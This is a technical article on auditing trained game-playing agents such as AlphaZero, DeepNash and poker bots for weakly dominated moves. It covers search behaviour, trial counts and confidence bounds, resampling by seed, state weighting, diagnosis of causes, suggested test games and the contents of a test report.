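Search doesn't reliably remove a dominated action either. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how AlphaZero simulates many continuations and picks moves according to how often it visited each one. Each simulation follows the action with the highest Q(a) + U(a), where Q(a) is the action's average result so far and

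U(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here P(a) is the network's probability for the action, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant. If two actions have the same average result, the search keeps their U values about equal, so it visits them roughly in proportion to P. In 1,000 simulations, the 30% action would get about 300 visits.

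Search can break some ties because it also tries poor replies. In the chess example, where one white move gives stalemate and another wins if Black makes a mistake, some simulations include that mistake, which raises the better move's average. But as the search runs longer, a smaller share of its simulations include the mistake.

Published results show how far a network and its search can differ. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse when it sampled moves from its network without searching. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a chess position in which the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's method, put 50.4% on a losing move, even though the program's value estimate correctly favoured the winning move. A good opponent would punish this error, so exploitability can detect it, but the example shows why an audit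 needs more than one number per state.

### How many trials an audit needs

If the tester can read the final probabilities, one look at each state is enough. If only moves are visible, the tester needs repeated trials. An agent that chooses the dominated action with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never choosing it in n independent trials. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

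p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no dominated choices in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%, which rules out frequent errors but not rare ones. An agent that errs once in 1,000 choices gets through 300 trials without an error 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors.

The formula assumes independent trials. A greedy agent with no other randomness makes the same choice every time it sees the same state, so 300 repeats of that state count as one trial. Testing mirrored boards or swapped suits helps only partly, because an agent that makes a mistake in one version will probably make it in the others.

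Training seeds matter even more when the tester is judging a training method. In a hypothetical example, the tester trains ten agents from different seeds and tests each in 30 states. Nine agents never choose the dominated action and one always does, so the overall rate is 10%. Treating the 300 results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%, which is far too narrow.

The tester should instead resample by seed, drawing ten agents at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keeping all 30 results for each agent drawn. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the rates runs from 0% to 30%.

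When every agent passes, resampling gives no useful interval because every resample has a rate of zero. The tester can instead use the number of agents that passed to bound how often training produces a flawed one. If the 30 states would reveal the flaw in any agent that has it, and all ten agents pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of training runs produce a flawed agent.

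For a single released agent, other training seeds are irrelevant, and the tester should resample groups of related states.

Rudolph and colleagues found that in one game, several configurations of PSRO, which repeatedly trains best responses, reached an equilibrium with some random seeds but not others. They picked the five best configurations for each method and game using three seeds, then reran them with ten new seeds so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate the final results. An audit that searches many states for the worst one needs the same precaution.

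### How to weight the states

Suppose an audit covers n states. In state i, the agent chooses the dominated action with probability pᵢ, and the dominance gap is gᵢ. Two simple summaries are

average rate = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ and average exposed loss = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ.

The second is the average amount the agent loses if the opponent plays the exposing move in every state. The two can give very different pictures, as in this constructed audit of two states:

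| | Probability of the dominated action | Dominance gap | Exposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.001 | $962 | $0.96 |
| State B | 0.5 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | – | $0.51 |

Fixing B would cut the average rate from 25% to 0.05% but the average loss by only 5%, because the other 95% of the loss comes from A. The tester should publish both averages along with the figures for each state.

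Weighting each state by how often self-play reaches it would hide the same kind of mistake that exploitability and win rates miss. In Guess-the-Ace, for example, if self-play has stopped producing offers, the state after an offer gets no weight, and the $962 mistake disappears from the summary.

Weighting each decision by how often self-play reaches it hides dominated actions that come after a move the opponent no longer makes. It doesn't hide Q in RPSQ, because every game reaches the decision where the agent can play Q, so the PSQ agent's one-third rate of playing it counts in full.

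*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), which studies attackers that remove legal actions from trained agents, uses a measure with this limitation. The measure scores a decision h as ρ(h) × δ(h), where ρ(h) is how often current play reaches the decision and δ(h) is the estimated payoff the agent loses when forced to play an action other than its best one. The sum of these scores over the decisions where the agent still had a choice correlated with the agent's reward at 0.81, compared with 0.77 for reach alone.

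This weighting makes sense for an attacker who wants to do damage in ordinary games. In Kuhn poker, removing the best action at the three highest-scoring decisions reduced the agent's reward to −0.29, compared with −0.19 for random removal, although the error ranges overlap. But a decision that current play never reaches scores zero, even if a mistake there could lead to a large loss.

A better compromise is to weight each state by the probability that the agent makes the choices needed to reach it. The guess in Guess-the-Ace keeps full weight, because the agent makes no choices before the offer, and a state the agent always avoids gets none.

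### Finding the cause

An agent may choose a dominated action because its developers made it act randomly, because training never broke a tie, or because it overestimates the action's payoff. The remedy depends on the cause.

Deliberate randomness gives every action a minimum probability. Kujur's simplest Q-learning agents act randomly 15% of the time. At a Leduc poker decision with three legal actions, this gives each action at least a 5% probability. A tester who left this exploration on would see even a perfect agent fold unbeatable hands. A training bonus for randomness has a similar effect, but the minimum then depends on the payoffs.

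Garrido-Merchán notes that a weakly dominated action is still the greedy choice for some opponent behaviour, while a strictly dominated action never is. An agent that estimates every payoff correctly against its training opponents can therefore still choose a weakly dominated action when it ties with the action that dominates it.

These comparisons help to tell the causes apart:

| Comparison | Deliberate randomness | Unbroken tie | Wrong estimate |
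|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the randomness, keeping the opponent fixed | rate falls | no consistent fall | usually little change |
| Compare late checkpoints | steady while the settings stay the same | drifts, or settles near an equal split | may fall as training visits the state more |
| Add an exact duplicate and an always-worse copy | agent plays even the always-worse copy | flawed copy is about as common as the duplicate | estimates for the copies disagree with the rules |

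Retraining the agent with a different entropy setting τ, the weight on the randomness bonus, is a useful numerical test. The agent with two actions plays the dominated one 27% of the time when τ is 0.05, the gap is 1 and the opponent plays the exposing move in 5% of games. Retraining it with τ at 0.01 would cut its use of the dominated action to 0.7%. If the opponent never played the exposing move, the agent would play the dominated action 50% of the time for every positive τ.

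The opponent must stay fixed during this comparison. If the tester also reduces the opponent's randomness, the opponent will probably play the exposing move less often. That could cancel the effect of the smaller τ and make deliberate randomness look like an unbroken tie.

To check for wrong payoff estimates, the tester can compare the agent's estimates with payoffs calculated from the rules against the same opponent. The difference between the agent's estimates for an action and its exact duplicate shows how large ordinary errors are. If the agent overestimates the flawed copy's payoff by much more than this, the wrong estimate is a likely cause of the agent choosing that copy.

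Grupen and colleagues provide a way to check whether an agent's moves follow its estimates. They turn the estimated values v(a) of the positions after each move into probabilities,

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ_b e^v(b),

and compare these with the probabilities π_p from the agent's search using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ π_p(a) ln[π_p(a)/π_v(a)]. The result is zero when the two match. For an agent that plays the dominated action 30% of the time, it is 0.08 if the two value estimates are equal and 0.40 if the dominated action's estimate is higher by 1.

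The measure detects disagreement between the agent's moves and its value estimates, so an agent that overestimates a dominated action and plays it accordingly could score zero. To check whether the agent is right, the tester still needs the payoffs from the rules.

### What researchers have measured in trained agents

A search found no published study that measures how often different deep reinforcement-learning agents choose weakly dominated actions. Gibson's Kuhn poker tournament used hand-built strategies. Kujur trained several kinds of agent on Kuhn and Leduc poker but reports their rewards and the damage from removed actions, not how often they chose dominated ones. Rudolph and colleagues report exploitability and head-to-head results for much larger games, but also omit this frequency.

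The closest direct measurement comes from Hex, where Lovering and colleagues found that their agent filled a dead or captured cell in 25% of tests. These fills were not proven to be dominated moves. The 25% is also a rate per game continuation, and each continuation contains many moves. If every test had 20 moves, each with an equal and independent chance of such a fill, the rate per move would be about 1.4%.

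They also tested 21 checkpoints, with search and with the network alone. On the tests of useful connection patterns, the agent's success rate rose earlier in training with search than without it. A tester who looked at only one checkpoint and one way of choosing moves could easily misjudge what the agent had learned.

Grupen and colleagues checked AlphaZero's value estimates in every legal tic-tac-toe position. The agent quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but some of its estimates were badly wrong, including confident predictions of a loss in won positions. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. The study did not measure dominated moves, but a tester could check for them in every position of a small game.

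The best evidence that rare bad moves can matter in a large game comes from DeepNash, a Stratego agent. Perolat and colleagues found that its network often gave small probabilities to moves that would lose a won game. Stratego games can last 2,000 moves, and an opponent could make harmless moves until the agent made one of these mistakes. A hypothetical agent with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each of 1,000 turns would blunder at least once in 63% of games.

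To reduce mistakes, DeepNash's developers trained the agent further with small action probabilities removed, then applied the threshold and rounding again during play. A former Stratego world champion still found occasional obvious mistakes, so they added a check that looks two moves ahead. The check makes favourable assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces and considers only replies that are safe for the opponent. If the estimated value is still more than 0.05 below that of the current position, DeepNash avoids the move whenever it has an alternative.

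This check affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns against people. It seemed to prevent some mistakes in those games, but it didn't significantly improve DeepNash's win rate against a version without it. So the win rate between two similar agents didn't show an apparent improvement in play against people. However, the check relies on the network's own estimates, and Perolat and colleagues didn't test whether the moves it rejected were weakly dominated.

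### Games for a first audit

Kuhn poker is a good game for checking the testing code. Ganzfried lists five dominated actions across the two players: either player calling with the Jack, either player folding the King, and player 2 checking the King after player 1 checks. A complete audit of them needs only five probabilities.

Checking the King earns the same as betting it if player 1 would fold, and one chip less if player 1 would call. Suppose player 2 checks the King with probability p after a check and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. Player 1 can then gain p/6 of a chip per hand by always checking the Queen and calling any bet. The audit should report p, and an exploitability program should report p/6 for player 2's seat. If they don't, the code has a mistake.

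For a larger test, Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a package that computes exact exploitability for their five games. One is 3×3 Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's stones and a player who tries an occupied cell must choose another. Player 1 has a strategy that always wins, so the value of the game is 1 and every possible player 2 has zero exploitability, even one that chooses cells at random. The exploitability of a pair of agents therefore depends only on player 1.

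Dominated actions are still easy to construct there. In one example, with the cells numbered 0 to 8 row by row, player 2 needs to connect left to right and has stones on cells 3 and 4, but doesn't know whether cell 5 is empty. Trying cell 5 weakly dominates trying cell 1, because it wins at once if cell 5 is empty. If cell 5 is occupied, player 2 can still try cell 1 on the same turn, and player 1 doesn't see the failed attempt.

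The flaw appears when player 1 has stones on cells 0, 2 and 8 and cell 5 is empty. If player 2 takes cell 1, player 1 can take cell 5 and connect top to bottom. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so the dominance gap is 2. A player 1 with an always-winning strategy would never allow this position.

The package could also support an exact version of the two-adversary procedure, though this is a proposal and not one of its published uses. It represents the players' strategies as vectors x and y and player 1's expected payoff as xᵀAy, where the matrix A describes the game. For an agent x_s and a comparator x_c in player 1's seat, the comparator's advantage against opponent y is

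(x_c − x_s)ᵀAy.

The package can already do both steps this test needs, which are multiplying a strategy by A and finding the best response to the result. The tester would apply them to x_c − x_s, then repeat this with the sign reversed. If the first maximum is positive and the second is zero, allowing for rounding, the comparator weakly dominates the agent. Rudolph and colleagues report that the multiplication takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds in their larger games, so the test could be much faster than training two adversaries. The test also works when actions are hidden, unlike Ganzfried's test for single actions.

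### What a test report should contain

Someone who wasn't involved in the test needs enough information to repeat it and to disagree with its conclusions. The report should include:

- The rules of the game, the payoff and the opponents considered, including any assumption that rules out some of their moves.
- The exact version of the agent, with its training seed, amount of search, temperature, thresholds and any random exploration. If the deployed agent uses different settings, the report should give both.
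- A legal way to reach each test state, the agent's own probability of playing towards it, the dominated action, the full plan that dominates it, the exposing move and the dominance gap.
- The proof of dominance, or the program and output that established it. If the evidence is a failed search for counterexamples, the report should describe the search and its budget.
- The network's probabilities and the moves actually played in every state tested, including those where the agent did well. The report should also explain whether the tester chose the states before seeing any results.
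- The number of trials, training seeds and groups of related states, with the confidence interval and the unit used for resampling.
- The average rate and the average exposed loss, with the weights and the figures for each state.
- The results of the controls, such as exact duplicates, always-worse copies and similar states where the other action dominates.
- The exploitability, win rate or Elo rating of the same version of the agent, so that readers can see whether those scores gave any sign of the flaw.
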